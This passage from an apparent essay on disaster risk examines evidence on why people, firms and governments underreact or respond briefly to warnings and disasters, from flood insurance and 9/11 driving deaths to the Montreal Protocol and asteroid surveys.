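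Her neighbour gives less weight to older evidence. Each year, he multiplies the weight of every past year's evidence by a factor δ. If δ is 0.8, to take an illustrative figure, a flood from ten years ago counts about a tenth as much as one this year, and he is in effect using five years of evidence instead of fifty. If his estimate also starts at 16%, the new flood raises it to 33%, and each dry year then cuts it by a fifth.

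Gallagher simulated both kinds of learner using the actual floods since 1958. When a new flood hit, the simulated response of a learner who used the full record was smaller and faded more slowly than the response seen in insurance sales. The simulations that best matched sales always had a learner who gave less weight to older floods.

This does not prove that anyone forgot, because Americans move often and newcomers may know nothing about earlier floods. If 5.5% of a town's residents leave each year, the average in Gallagher's data, only about 60% of those who saw a flood will still be there nine years later. Gallagher found that a model in which people knew only about floods since their arrival could also fit the insurance sales. Insurance fell back quickly in growing towns, which have more newcomers, but stayed near its higher level in shrinking towns. However, counties with high migration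 did not show the larger response that this explanation predicts. He had only town totals, so he could not see whether the people who dropped their policies had moved away. In a summary for the London School of Economics, he pointed out that owners made little use of information about old floods, even though official maps already took those floods into account.

A large jump after a disaster can be reasonable. The floods Gallagher studied were common enough that one more added little to the record. But if a place has had one flood in a hundred years and then has another, a learner with no other evidence should roughly double her estimate, from 1/100 to 2/101. She would then need about 99 dry years to return to 1%. For very rare dangers, therefore, the quick return to normal suggests an error more than the jump does.

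Some people who cancelled their policies may have been no worse off. According to Gallagher, most owners pay 30 to 40% more for flood insurance than their expected damage, although Yudkowsky describes it as heavily subsidised. Someone who can afford the loss might reasonably decline insurance at that price. It is harder to explain why the same person would pay that price in the year after a flood but refuse it eight years later.

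### Company managers after hurricanes

Managers might do better than homeowners, because companies have specialists and committees to check their judgement. Dessaint and Matray (2017), in *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, tested this with 11,948 American companies and 15 hurricanes between 1989 and 2008 that each did more than $5 billion of damage. They focused on companies headquartered in the nearest counties that the hurricane had spared, comparing them with companies farther away. They took cash holdings as a sign of how worried managers were, because companies hold cash partly as a reserve against sudden losses.

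The neighbouring companies increased their cash by a little over 1% of their total assets, or about 15 million dollars on average. The increase was largest two to three quarters after the hurricane and disappeared within two years. At the peak, managers were also 62% more likely than usual to mention hurricane risk in their official filings. Yet the frequency of American hurricanes has been roughly stable since 1850, and Dessaint and Matray found that one strike did not make another more likely.

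They estimated that a hurricane costs a company in its path about 14 million dollars, and that the neighbouring companies had a 6 to 9% chance of being in the path of one. The expected loss was therefore

0.06 to 0.09 × 14 million dollars = about 0.8 to 1.3 million dollars.

So the companies set aside more than ten times their expected loss, but this comparison exaggerates their mistake. A company that puts money in reserve still has the money, unlike one that pays an insurance premium. To cover a loss of 14 million dollars without borrowing, a company needs 14 million dollars whether the chance of the loss is 6% or 60%. The true cost is what the money could have earned elsewhere. Dessaint and Matray found that investors valued the companies' cash less after the hurricane, which suggests that investors thought some of it was wasted.

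The timing is better evidence of a mistake. The risk was the same before the hurricane, just after it and two years later, so a reserve worth holding at one of those times was worth holding at all three.

Companies added cash after the first and second hurricanes nearby, but hardly at all from the third onwards. Disruption to the local economy does not easily explain this pattern, since each hurricane would have caused some. Nor does it easily explain why American companies in earthquake zones added cash after violent earthquakes abroad, which could hardly have disrupted their business. Dessaint and Matray think managers stopped reacting because nearby hurricanes no longer seemed unusual, but could not tell whether these more experienced managers also judged the risk better in calm years.

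Large companies reacted less than small ones. They could borrow more easily and depended less on local customers, but they also seemed to make more decisions collectively. Dessaint and Matray measured collective decision-making crudely, by counting the word "committee" in company filings.

Professional investors show a similar pattern. *Do Fund Managers Misestimate Climatic Disaster Risk* (Alok, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) found that fund managers close to a disaster avoided shares in companies from the affected area far more than distant managers did, and that this aversion weakened with time and distance. Fich and Xu (2025) studied 357,649 votes by investment funds on environmental proposals in *Do salient climatic risks affect shareholder voting?*. Funds were more likely to support such proposals just after a hurricane hit their home area, even at companies the hurricane had not touched.

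### Driving instead of flying

People can also avoid a striking danger by accepting a less visible one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying, and in October airline passengers travelled 20% fewer miles than a year earlier. Gigerenzer (2004), in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, argued that some of them drove instead, and that the resulting road deaths outnumbered the passengers killed on the four hijacked planes. He estimated that there were 353 extra deaths in the last three months of 2001.

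Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, extended the estimate of extra road deaths after the September 11 attacks to a full year. Before the attacks, Americans were driving 0.9% more miles than in the previous year. Over the next twelve months the increase was about 3%, and then it fell to 0.5%. In the last three months of 2001 it was 5.2% on rural interstate highways, where people make many of their long journeys. Fatal crashes exceeded their usual level in each of the twelve months, by 1,505 in total. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, this gave 1,595 extra deaths, about six times the 256 deaths on the planes.

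Any estimate of the extra road deaths after the September 11 attacks depends on how many deaths one would have expected without the attacks. Sivak and Flannagan, in *Consequences for road traffic fatalities of the reduction in flying*, recalculated the extra deaths using the trend during the first eight months of 2001. Kuss, in *An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, raised the ecological fallacy as a problem, which is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for a whole population. Even if flying fell while road deaths rose nationally, the people who died might not otherwise have flown.

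In 2009 Su and colleagues disputed that driving had risen beyond its usual trend. They found that deaths had increased only in the north-east, and suggested that stress had made people drive worse. State figures, however, suggest that driving did rise more than usual. In the last three months of 2001, people drove 27 more miles a month than a year earlier, compared with an average increase of 10 miles in the same months of the previous five years. Stress may still have played a part, because deaths per mile also rose by about 4%.

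Gigerenzer's figures suggest that extra driving explains only some of the additional deaths. The 1,505 additional fatal crashes were an increase of about 4% on the usual 36,000 or so a year, but driving grew only about two percentage points faster than before the attacks. If each mile was as dangerous as usual, the extra miles would explain only about half of the increase. Some people may also have driven because new security checks had made flying slower, rather than because they were afraid. So 1,595 is a safer estimate of how much road deaths rose after the attacks than of how many people died because they were afraid to fly.

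The harm also depended on what people could do instead. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. López-Rousseau (2005), in *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk*, found that Spaniards avoided trains afterwards, but with no additional road deaths. Train travel recovered after two months, and road traffic fell. Gigerenzer suggested that this was because Spaniards relied less on cars than Americans, had better public transport and had lived with terrorism for decades. In the United States, too, driving after the September 11 attacks rose most in states with many miles of highway per inhabitant, which mattered more than closeness to New York.

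### Disasters that almost happened

A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but for luck. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argued that organisations struggle to learn from near misses because managers count them as successes and feel safer afterwards.

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, told some participants about near misses, earlier storms that could have caused serious damage but had not. These participants were less likely to buy flood insurance, both among the general public and among people with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters. In another study, participants decided whether to leave before a hurricane. Information about a near miss still had a strong effect when the researchers varied the stated probability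 of damage.

Taking comfort from an escape can be reasonable. Suppose a homeowner thinks her roof is equally likely to be strong, with a 5% chance of failing in a bad storm, or weak, with a 50% chance. If it survives one, she should put the probability that it is strong at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.5), or about 66%. But if she already knows the chance of damage, she learns nothing new about it from an escape. The evacuation study is more persuasive because its participants were shown the probability.

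A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they see it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) call a near miss "resilient" if people see it as a disaster that did not happen, and "vulnerable" if they see it as one that almost happened. People who see a near miss as resilient tend to underestimate the danger and take more risks, while those who see it as vulnerable are more willing to protect themselves. If a tree falls in a storm and lands beside a house, the owner may conclude that the house came through safely or that the next tree could hit it. Near misses involving AI systems can also be interpreted either way.

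How people interpret a near miss depends partly on whether they see signs of harm. In the experiments, a near miss with no visible harm made people less careful, but one with clear signs of harm did not. People also differ in how they tend to interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a questionnaire, tested on 298 people, that measures this tendency, and people's scores helped predict how they would respond to a new case.

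This may explain why managers who narrowly escaped a hurricane became more cautious, while participants in the experiments became less cautious. The managers could see serious damage in the surrounding region, but many participants knew only that nothing had happened. House prices also suggest that people take a nearby disaster as a warning. Bakkensen, Ding and Ma cite a study that found prices fell by about 8.3% in a North Carolina county after Hurricane Floyd. They explain that researchers often look at homes the water did not reach, to separate the effect of fear on prices from the effect of damage.

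Most near-miss experiments use written scenarios, and people may act differently when a real storm is coming. Dillon describes a study of two hurricanes in 1996. Some residents of South Carolina left home before Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions. They had good reason to judge the new warning separately, since one storm's change of course is little help in predicting where the next will go.

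### Size, direction and duration

The number of people who see a disaster and how unusual it seems to them appear to predict how strongly people will respond better than what it reveals about the risk. If so, a disaster that closely resembles several earlier ones should produce little response, even if it does just as much damage. Most people may do nothing in any case. The average responses to floods and hurricanes were modest, and a large increase in news coverage need not mean a large increase in precautions.

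It is harder to predict whether living through a disaster will leave people more or less safe. They try to avoid the event they have just seen however they can, and whether this helps depends on how dangerous the alternative is. If they noticed only that they escaped harm, they may take fewer precautions than before.

The responses also differed in how long they lasted. Spanish train travel was affected for about two months, American driving for a year, company cash for less than two years and flood insurance for up to nine years. This may be because people choose how to travel before every trip, while insured homeowners only have to pay when a renewal notice arrives. If so, a response lasts longer when people can continue it without making a new decision, but this is a guess, because the cases differ in many other ways.

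Gallagher suggested insurance contracts that run for several years or renew automatically, so that people who buy after a flood stay covered. But he noted that some homeowners may buy too much insurance after seeing a flood on television that had little to do with their own risk, and a ten-year contract would keep them paying for it.

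## Why do governments act late when experts have warned them?

Officials may put off protection even when they and their advisers judge the danger correctly, because they gain little by preventing a disaster and a good deal by helping afterwards. The Dutch state left its dikes too low for fourteen years after appointing a committee to study the danger, and forgetting is unlikely to explain that delay.

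### What voters reward

The American government spends money on natural disaster relief, such as compensating farmers for lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning. From 1985 to 2004, disasters did an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year. The government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of about 16 to 1.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, asked whether voters encourage governments to act late. They studied almost all of the 3,141 US counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each election, they recorded the county's vote for the president's party, the damage from disasters over the previous three years, and the federal money it received for relief and preparedness. They compared each county with itself at other elections and allowed for national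 swings, so the results do not simply reflect that some counties flood often or always vote Republican.

Relief spending won votes for the president's party, which gained about 0.77 percentage points in a county when relief there rose from $1 to $10 per person. In a separate calculation, Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% rise in relief across the whole country, or about $122 million, would win about 4,500 votes, at roughly $27,000 each. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, even when projects began and ended within one presidential term, so the problem is not just that a successor gets the credit. Voters also seemed to reward only relief that went directly to individuals, not relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. Healy and Malhotra could not properly test whether voters would reward preparedness money paid to individuals, because only 0.4% of preparedness spending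 took that form.

They also estimated what preparedness achieves. A county that received 1% more of it over two presidential terms had about 0.105% less damage in the next term. Damage averaged $47 billion a term, and preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two terms, so each dollar saved

(0.00105 × $47 billion) / (0.01 × $670 million) ≈ $7.37

in a single four-year term. Flood defences go on working after that, but they wear out, and a saving in the distant future is worth less than one today. Healy and Malhotra assumed 6% wear and 4% interest a year, which together divide the value of the benefit by about 1.48 each term. The total return on a dollar is then

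7.37/1.48 + 7.37/1.48² + 7.37/1.48³ + … ≈ $15.

The 95% confidence interval for the 0.105% figure runs from about 0.02% to 0.19%, so the total return could be anywhere between roughly $3 and $28. The return is also an average for past projects, and the next dollar would achieve less if the government had already chosen the most urgent ones. Some of the measured benefit may also come from other improvements that counties were making to their defences when they received the grants. Still, the return at the bottom of the range is about three times the cost, which leaves some room for these problems.

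A voter could behave like this without misjudging risk, though Healy and Malhotra call the voters myopic. She knows roughly how she would have managed without a relief cheque, but she cannot see the flood that a levee prevented, and she cannot easily tell whether a president was prudent or lucky. A president could also judge the danger correctly and still spend money where it wins votes. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told Healy and Malhotra that the agency had moved towards relief partly because of criticism after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew. The critics had focused on failures to help the victims.

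A striking disaster can change what voters want for a while. In January 2005 experts called the flood danger in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, and support was even higher in Los Angeles County, which most of the work would not protect. In New Orleans, 30% of residents in late 2006 ranked repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2% of voters named flood protection as their top concern, though the two surveys asked different questions, so the real fall was probably smaller. Similarly, after Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government began to improve the city's levees and planned to finish in 1978, but the work was still incomplete when Katrina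 struck.

Some evidence suggests that information could change what voters reward. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes research that traced opposition to preparedness spending to a lack of information rather than a lack of experience with disasters. In the late 1990s FEMA tried to make preparedness more visible by giving 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and bringing in businesses and local leaders. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the change in the governing Democrats' vote was 1.9% more favourable in the counties with grants than elsewhere. However, FEMA chose the communities, and Healy and Malhotra treat the result as only suggestive.

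### Deaths that nobody can predict

Some deaths are much easier to foresee than others, even when the expected number is the same. Suppose dangerous road junctions kill about ten people a year, and a laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 100,000. Each danger kills ten people a year on average. An official who serves for five years and ignores the junctions will probably see about fifty deaths, but if she ignores the laboratory, there is a 99.95% chance that it will kill nobody during her time in office.

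Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt (2016), in *Underprotection of unpredictable statistical lives compared to predictable ones*, argue that society usually takes less care to prevent deaths from unlikely events than deaths whose number can be predicted fairly accurately. One reason is that small probabilities are hard to estimate, and common methods tend to underestimate them. Another is that people and institutions often have rational incentives to act as though the risk were smaller than it is. An official, for example, would have to pay for safety now, while her successors would almost certainly get the benefit.

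A danger that looks negligible to each decision-maker may be close to certain for society. If a thousand laboratories each run an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of an accident every year, the chance of at least one accident is about 10% in a year and 95% over thirty years. A national regulator therefore has much more reason to expect an accident than any single laboratory director. Lipsitch and colleagues see no ethical reason to protect the unpredictable victims less. According to a summary by the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Cotton-Barratt worked, they regard the neglect as a market failure that regulation or other policies may need to correct. But giving the decision to a government only partly solves the problem, because the government may still face elections every few years.

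### Why an honest warning may not be believed

Preventing some dangers also requires many people or countries to change what they do, which they will do only if they believe the warning. *Cassandra's Curse* (Colo, 2022) uses game theory to study why scientific forecasts of rare events so often go unheeded. *Communication Failure* (Colo and Pommey, 2026) develops the model further. In this model, everyone is rational and the expert knows the truth, yet the public may still have good reason to ignore her.

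The model has n contributors, such as countries that burn fossil fuels. Each gains from its own activity but adds to a harm that all of them suffer. Contributor i ends up with

B(eᵢ) − φ · D(e₁, …, eₙ),

where eᵢ is how much it emits, B is its private benefit, D is the damage from everyone's emissions combined, and φ is how severely that damage hurts each contributor. Only the expert knows φ. She makes a public statement about it that the contributors cannot check, and each then decides how much to emit. The contributors care only about themselves. The expert cares about the total welfare of all of them, and they know it.

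Suppose there are ten contributors, and the harm to each is φ, which could be anything from 1 to 10. Each contributor considers only the harm to itself. The expert counts the harm to all ten, so she wants each to act as though φ were ten times as large. If φ is 1, she wants them to believe it is 10, the worst case. If φ is higher, she wants them to believe it is more than 10, but 10 is the nearest she can get. She therefore has a reason to announce 10 whatever she has found. The contributors can work this out, so they learn nothing from her statement.

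With only three contributors, she would want them to act as though φ were 3 when it is 1. If she announced 10, they would cut back too far, even by her own standard, so she has some reason to distinguish mild dangers from severe ones, and a rough warning may be credible.

Colo and Pommey prove that communication fails completely whenever the number of contributors is at least as large as the ratio of the worst possible harm to the mildest:

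n ≥ φ_max / φ_min.

Under some fairly modest extra assumptions, credible warning fails even sooner, once n times the mildest harm equals or exceeds the harm people already expect. If every level of harm from 1 to 10 is equally likely, people expect 5.5, so six contributors are enough for it to fail. With about 200 countries, the first condition allows a credible warning only if the worst case is more than 200 times as bad as the mildest.

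Colo and Pommey think that scientists tell the truth without exaggerating, but that listeners discount what they hear because they sense that the experts' interests differ from their own. They cite experiments by Arthur Lupia in which people's trust in a source depended on whether they thought it was competent and shared their interests. Once he accounted for these two beliefs, party and ideology explained nothing more about people's trust.

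The model leaves out several things that make real warnings more believable. Listeners can check some forecasts later, and a scientist who always predicts the worst will lose her reputation. The model also has only one expert, so its result applies only where people have a single unified source of information, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Summary* of the paper. Rival experts might make communication better or worse.

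The model also does not explain the Dutch case, even though van Veen used the pen name "Dr. Cassandra". He was warning a single state that would bear almost the whole loss. With only one contributor, private and common interests do not conflict, so his superiors had no reason of this kind to doubt him. The model fits dangers that many countries create together, such as climate change, much better than it fits a country's neglect of its own dikes.

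### The tragedy of the uncommons

In the tragedy of the commons, villagers overgraze a shared pasture because each gains from adding a cow while all share the damage. They can see the grass thinning, and in time they may agree on rules. Wiener uses the term "tragedy of the uncommons" for the neglect of catastrophes so rare that societies get no such lessons. He attributes this neglect to the unavailability heuristic, mass numbing and underdeterrence.

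The unavailability heuristic leads people to disregard a danger because they can't recall an example of it. Mass numbing, which Slovic described, is people's weak response to growing numbers of victims. Both are individual biases, whereas underdeterrence results from incentives and would remain even if everyone judged the risk perfectly.

The law deters people from careless behaviour by making them pay for the harm they cause, but nobody can pay more than they own. Suppose that a company worth $100 million has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. The company can lose only its $100 million, so its own expected loss is

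(1/1,000) × $100 million = $100,000 a year.

A company can lose no more in a lawsuit than it owns, so if it cares only about money, it will spend no more than that on removing a risk. A large enough catastrophe could also destroy the courts that would hear the case. Politicians face a similar limit, because voters usually punish them for failing to prevent a disaster by removing them from office, whether a thousand people died or a million.

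The remedy depends on the cause. A vivid story might give people an example to recall, but it would not make a company liable for more than it owns. To address that limit, a government would have to require insurance or set safety rules in advance.

### How an issue reaches the agenda

Even a government with good incentives can deal with only a few problems at once. In a 1972 essay on the environment, the economist Anthony Downs described how an issue gains and loses public attention. At first, experts may be alarmed while the public takes little notice. Then some event makes the public suddenly concerned, but also optimistic that the country can solve the problem without much sacrifice. As people learn how much a solution would cost, and how many of them benefit from the way things are, their interest declines and another issue takes its place.

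Downs thought that agencies and programmes set up at the height of public concern often continue after it has passed, and that the issue goes on receiving more attention than it did before. A short burst of concern can have lasting effects if it produces a law or an institution. The Dutch government was still building its sea defences thirty years after the flood, long after the disaster had stopped being front-page news. But Downs did not say how long each stage should last, so it is hard to find a case that would prove him wrong.

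The political scientist John Kingdon gave more weight to what happens before the public takes notice. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport in and around the American government. He described three largely separate streams: the problems officials know about, the proposals specialists develop, and political conditions such as elections and the national mood. An issue is most likely to lead to a decision when somebody connects all three, and Kingdon called the brief opportunity to do so a policy window.

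The opportunity to act after a disaster is brief, so there is rarely time to start working on a solution then. Before the 1953 flood, the Dutch had already begun to study how to close the sea-arms. If they had not, public concern might have faded before the engineers knew what to build.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines the events that open such windows, which he calls focusing events. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and it harms a particular area or group or reveals the possibility of greater harm to them. The public and officials learn of it at about the same time, so officials cannot decide privately how to present it before the public finds out. One example is the grounding of the oil tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska in March 1989. Congress had argued over oil-spill bills for years before the grounding, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990.

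Birkland found that similar amounts of damage could lead to different debates in Congress. After earthquakes, an organised community of scientists and engineers was ready to argue for safer buildings. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, and Congress spent more of its time on relief. This supports Kingdon's view that a disaster leads to more policy change when people have a proposal ready. It also puts dangers that build up slowly at a disadvantage, because they may never produce a sudden event that prompts debate.

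These accounts are easy to fit to a case once the outcome is known. If a law follows a disaster, one can say that the disaster opened a window, and if no law follows, that one of the streams was missing. Severe disasters also attract more news coverage and give governments better reasons to act, so a law that follows heavy coverage does not show that the coverage mattered. Testing whether coverage matters requires cases in which the amount of it varied for reasons unrelated to the danger.

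### Competing news and disaster relief

Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, describe two similar storms in India, only one of which received American aid. In May 1999 a storm reportedly killed 278 people on the day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The American networks' evening news covered the shooting but not the storm, and the United States sent no relief. The other storm had killed 250 people about a year earlier, when there was less competing news. The networks covered it, and two days later the American ambassador declared a disaster, which released aid.

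Eisensee and Strömberg looked for the same pattern in 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The United States sent relief to 19% of them. To measure competing news, they used the dates of the Olympic Games and the minutes each evening's broadcasts gave to their top three items. On the day of the verdict in the O. J. Simpson murder trial, for example, the top three items took up an average of sixteen and a half minutes. The Olympics do not affect how severe a foreign disaster is, so if disasters received less help during the Games, the likely reason was that they received less coverage.

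A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to appear on the news than one on an ordinary day, and 5 or 6 points less likely to receive relief. It had to kill about three times as many people to have the same chance of relief. When the top three news items ran 2.4 minutes longer than usual, the chance of coverage fell by about 4 points and the chance of relief by about 3.

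From these figures, Eisensee and Strömberg estimated how much the coverage itself affected relief. Most disasters are either so severe that the United States will send relief without coverage or so small that it never will, so across all disasters, coverage probably raised the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points. For disasters that reached the news only when little else was happening, the estimate was about 68 points. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from about 20 points to more than 100, but even 20 points would be a substantial effect.

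One objection is that big news stories might distract officials as well as broadcasters. Eisensee and Strömberg left out the Summer Olympics of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984, which created political issues of their own, and the result hardly changed. They also tried excluding, for each year, the third of disasters with the most competing news. The estimated effect of coverage was much the same, though less certain. It is hard to see why officials would send more relief when there was little other news, unless coverage of the disaster influenced them.

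Eisensee and Strömberg's study is among the best evidence that media attention changes what a government does, but it concerns an unusually easy decision. An ambassador could declare a disaster alone, and the declaration initially released no more than $25,000, or $50,000 from 2002. A programme to prevent disasters needs a budget and the agreement of many people over many years, so an evening's news coverage may affect it much less. Eisensee and Strömberg also could not tell why coverage mattered. Officials might have wanted good publicity, faced pressure from voters or taken the coverage as a sign that the public cared.

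Television coverage also did not direct help to where it would save the most lives. By one estimate, which allows for other differences between disasters, about 39,000 people would have to die in a food shortage for it to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic disaster that killed one person. A disaster in Africa had to kill 45 times as many people as one in Europe to have the same chance. Famines kill slowly, with few sudden events to film, so a government that follows the news will tend to neglect them.

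### Two early actions

Governments have sometimes acted on a warning before a disaster, for example by searching for dangerous asteroids and by signing a treaty to protect the ozone layer.

| | Asteroid surveys | Ozone treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1980–81: scientists link the dinosaurs' extinction to an impact, and NASA holds a workshop on the danger | 1974: chemists warn that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy ozone |
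| Vivid image or event | July 1994: a comet strikes Jupiter | May 1985: British scientists report the Antarctic "ozone hole" |
| Available remedy | 1992: a NASA committee publishes a plan for a telescope survey | 1970s: other ways to make sprays; 1986: industry expects substitutes for other uses within about five years |
| Decision | 1998: NASA sets out to find 90% of the largest nearby asteroids in ten years | September 1987: governments sign the Montreal Protocol |

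Both cases are successes, so they provide only limited evidence. Governments may have done nothing about other dangers that also had a clear warning, a striking image and a cheap remedy, and those cases are less likely to become famous. The dates can still rule out some explanations.

### Asteroids

In March 1989 an asteroid passed at less than twice the distance of the Moon, and astronomers discovered it only afterwards. The following year, Congress told NASA to study how to find more asteroids. The resulting 1992 plan proposed six telescopes that would find most objects at least a kilometre across within 25 years. They would have cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and NASA did not fund them.

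In July 1994, fragments of Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks, some about as large as the Earth. Astronomers had predicted the collision more than a year before, so telescopes around the world were watching. That same week, the science committee of the House of Representatives asked NASA for a plan to find 90% of large near-Earth objects within ten years. NASA adopted the goal in 1998. That March, an asteroid that astronomers thought might come very close to Earth in 2028 caused brief alarm, and two Hollywood films about impacts came out that summer.

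Congress had asked for the work four years before the collision with Jupiter, so the collision cannot explain why the work began, though it may well have made the idea easier to take seriously. NASA committed itself only four years after the collision, and by then there was a better way to search. From 1998 a search using an Air Force telescope and sensitive electronic detectors, developed for tracking satellites, found large numbers of asteroids without anyone having to build the six telescopes in the plan. NASA's share of the search cost only a few million dollars a year, and no industry stood to lose from it.

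Later events suggest that cost mattered a great deal. NASA reached its 90% goal by about 2011. In 2005 Congress had set a harder goal, to find 90% of objects at least 140 metres across by 2020, but it did not provide enough money, and NASA missed the deadline by a wide margin. NASA missed it despite a much more direct warning in 2013, when an object about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people. NASA's asteroid budget roughly doubled the next year, to about $40 million, which was still not enough to meet the target.

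An asteroid survey reduces the risk only if it gives people time to deflect a dangerous object or move out of its way. So far its main benefit has been reassurance, because astronomers have found no large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet observed the damage, but many American consumers stopped buying the sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned most of them. Canada, Sweden and Norway also acted.

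The first restrictions on CFCs came seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. They covered CFCs in aerosol sprays, which pump sprays or other gases could easily replace. CFCs in refrigerators and insulating foam had no ready substitute, and governments mostly left those uses alone. Interest then declined much as Downs would have expected, partly because forecasts became less alarming. The American National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of long-run ozone loss from CFCs from about 16% in 1979 to between 2 and 4% by 1984. The convention on the ozone layer that governments signed in March 1985 contained no limits on CFCs.

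Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third in the southern spring. Satellite maps soon showed that the loss covered the continent. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol and committed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, disputed that the ozone hole had persuaded governments to sign. He wrote that the delegates set it aside because scientists had not yet explained it. The political scientist Karen Litfin replied that the hole had still created a sense of crisis that made strict limits easier to accept. Both could be right, since negotiators could leave the hole out of their calculations and still have to deal with ministers who had seen the maps.

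Two other things had changed by 1987. The previous year DuPont, the largest producer, had come out in favour of international limits and said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The Environmental Protection Agency had also estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits in the trillions, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer. It found that cutting CFCs would be well worth the cost even if no other country did so. The United States, which used the most CFCs, therefore had little of the usual incentive to delay and leave a shared problem to other countries.

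The hole may have influenced governments, which moved from no limits to a 50% cut in the thirty months after March 1985. But the timing alone cannot separate its effect from that of the substitutes or the American calculations. Governments' agreement in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely by 2000 is easier to explain. Research flights in August and September 1987 found strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs was causing the hole, and an international panel confirmed the link in March 1988. DuPont announced within days that it would stop making CFCs. The public had already been looking at pictures of the hole for several years by 1990. The new developments were the proof of its cause and growing confidence that industry could do without the chemicals.

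## Is a late response always a mistake?

Sixteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the agreement to phase them out completely. In that time, scientists established what was causing the ozone hole, and industry found ways to manage without the chemicals. A full ban in 1974 would have cost more and rested on an unconfirmed theory. But CFCs stay in the air for decades, and the hole still opens over Antarctica every spring. Judging a delay means comparing what people learned by waiting with the harm they could no longer undo.

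### What waiting can buy

Suppose a government hears of a danger that has a 10% chance of being real. It can act now at a cost of 10, which always works, or it can wait a year and find out. If the danger is real, acting then also costs 10 but works only with probability q, and failure costs 200. The average cost of waiting is

0.1 × (10 + (1 − q) × 200) = 21 − 20q.

Acting now costs 10, so waiting is cheaper whenever q, the chance that a late response works, is above 0.55. If q is 0.9, waiting costs 3 on average. Over ten such warnings, acting on all of them would cost a government 100, while waiting would cost it about 30 on average.

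The saving comes from the nine warnings in ten that turn out to be wrong. People tend to forget these warnings when they look back at a disaster. Yudkowsky makes this point about the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal lost its flexibility in the cold. The seals had shown signs of trouble, and fixing them looks cheap in hindsight. But to prevent the accident, NASA would have had to deal with every warning that seemed equally serious, without knowing which one mattered.

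A government that acts quickly may guard against the wrong thing. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe the reaction to the crash of TWA Flight 800, which killed 230 people in 1996. Many people suspected a bomb. A White House commission proposed new security measures 45 days after its creation, and within another month President Clinton had signed most of them into law, at an estimated cost to taxpayers of $400 million a year. In 2000 investigators concluded that the probable cause was an explosion of vapour in a fuel tank. Kuran and Sunstein add that the measures may have caused deaths, because they made flying slower and more expensive, which encouraged people to drive. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, argues more generally that precautions create hazards of their own, so nobody can be cautious about everything.

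Some precautions are also hard to undo. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a decision is irreversible and better information is coming, it is worth giving something up to keep the choice open. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, count this "irreversibility effect" among the debates with a lasting influence on environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher were thinking of wild land, and their argument favoured leaving it alone because development could not be undone. The same argument favours delaying a sea wall if the irreversible step is spending the money, but building it if the irreversible step is the flood.

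### When the harm can't be undone

Irreversible harm lowers q, because a late response can prevent only the harm still to come. If half of the loss of 200 occurs before the year is out, even a perfect late response leaves a loss of 100, which is equivalent on average to q = 0.5. Waiting then costs 11, so acting now is better. In the worst case, the first proof of the danger is the catastrophe itself. Then q is zero, and waiting costs 20 on average, even if the government saves the 10 it would have spent on a hopeless response.

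A larger loss also makes waiting harder to justify. If failure causes a loss of 2,000 instead of 200, a late response has to work more than 95.5% of the time.

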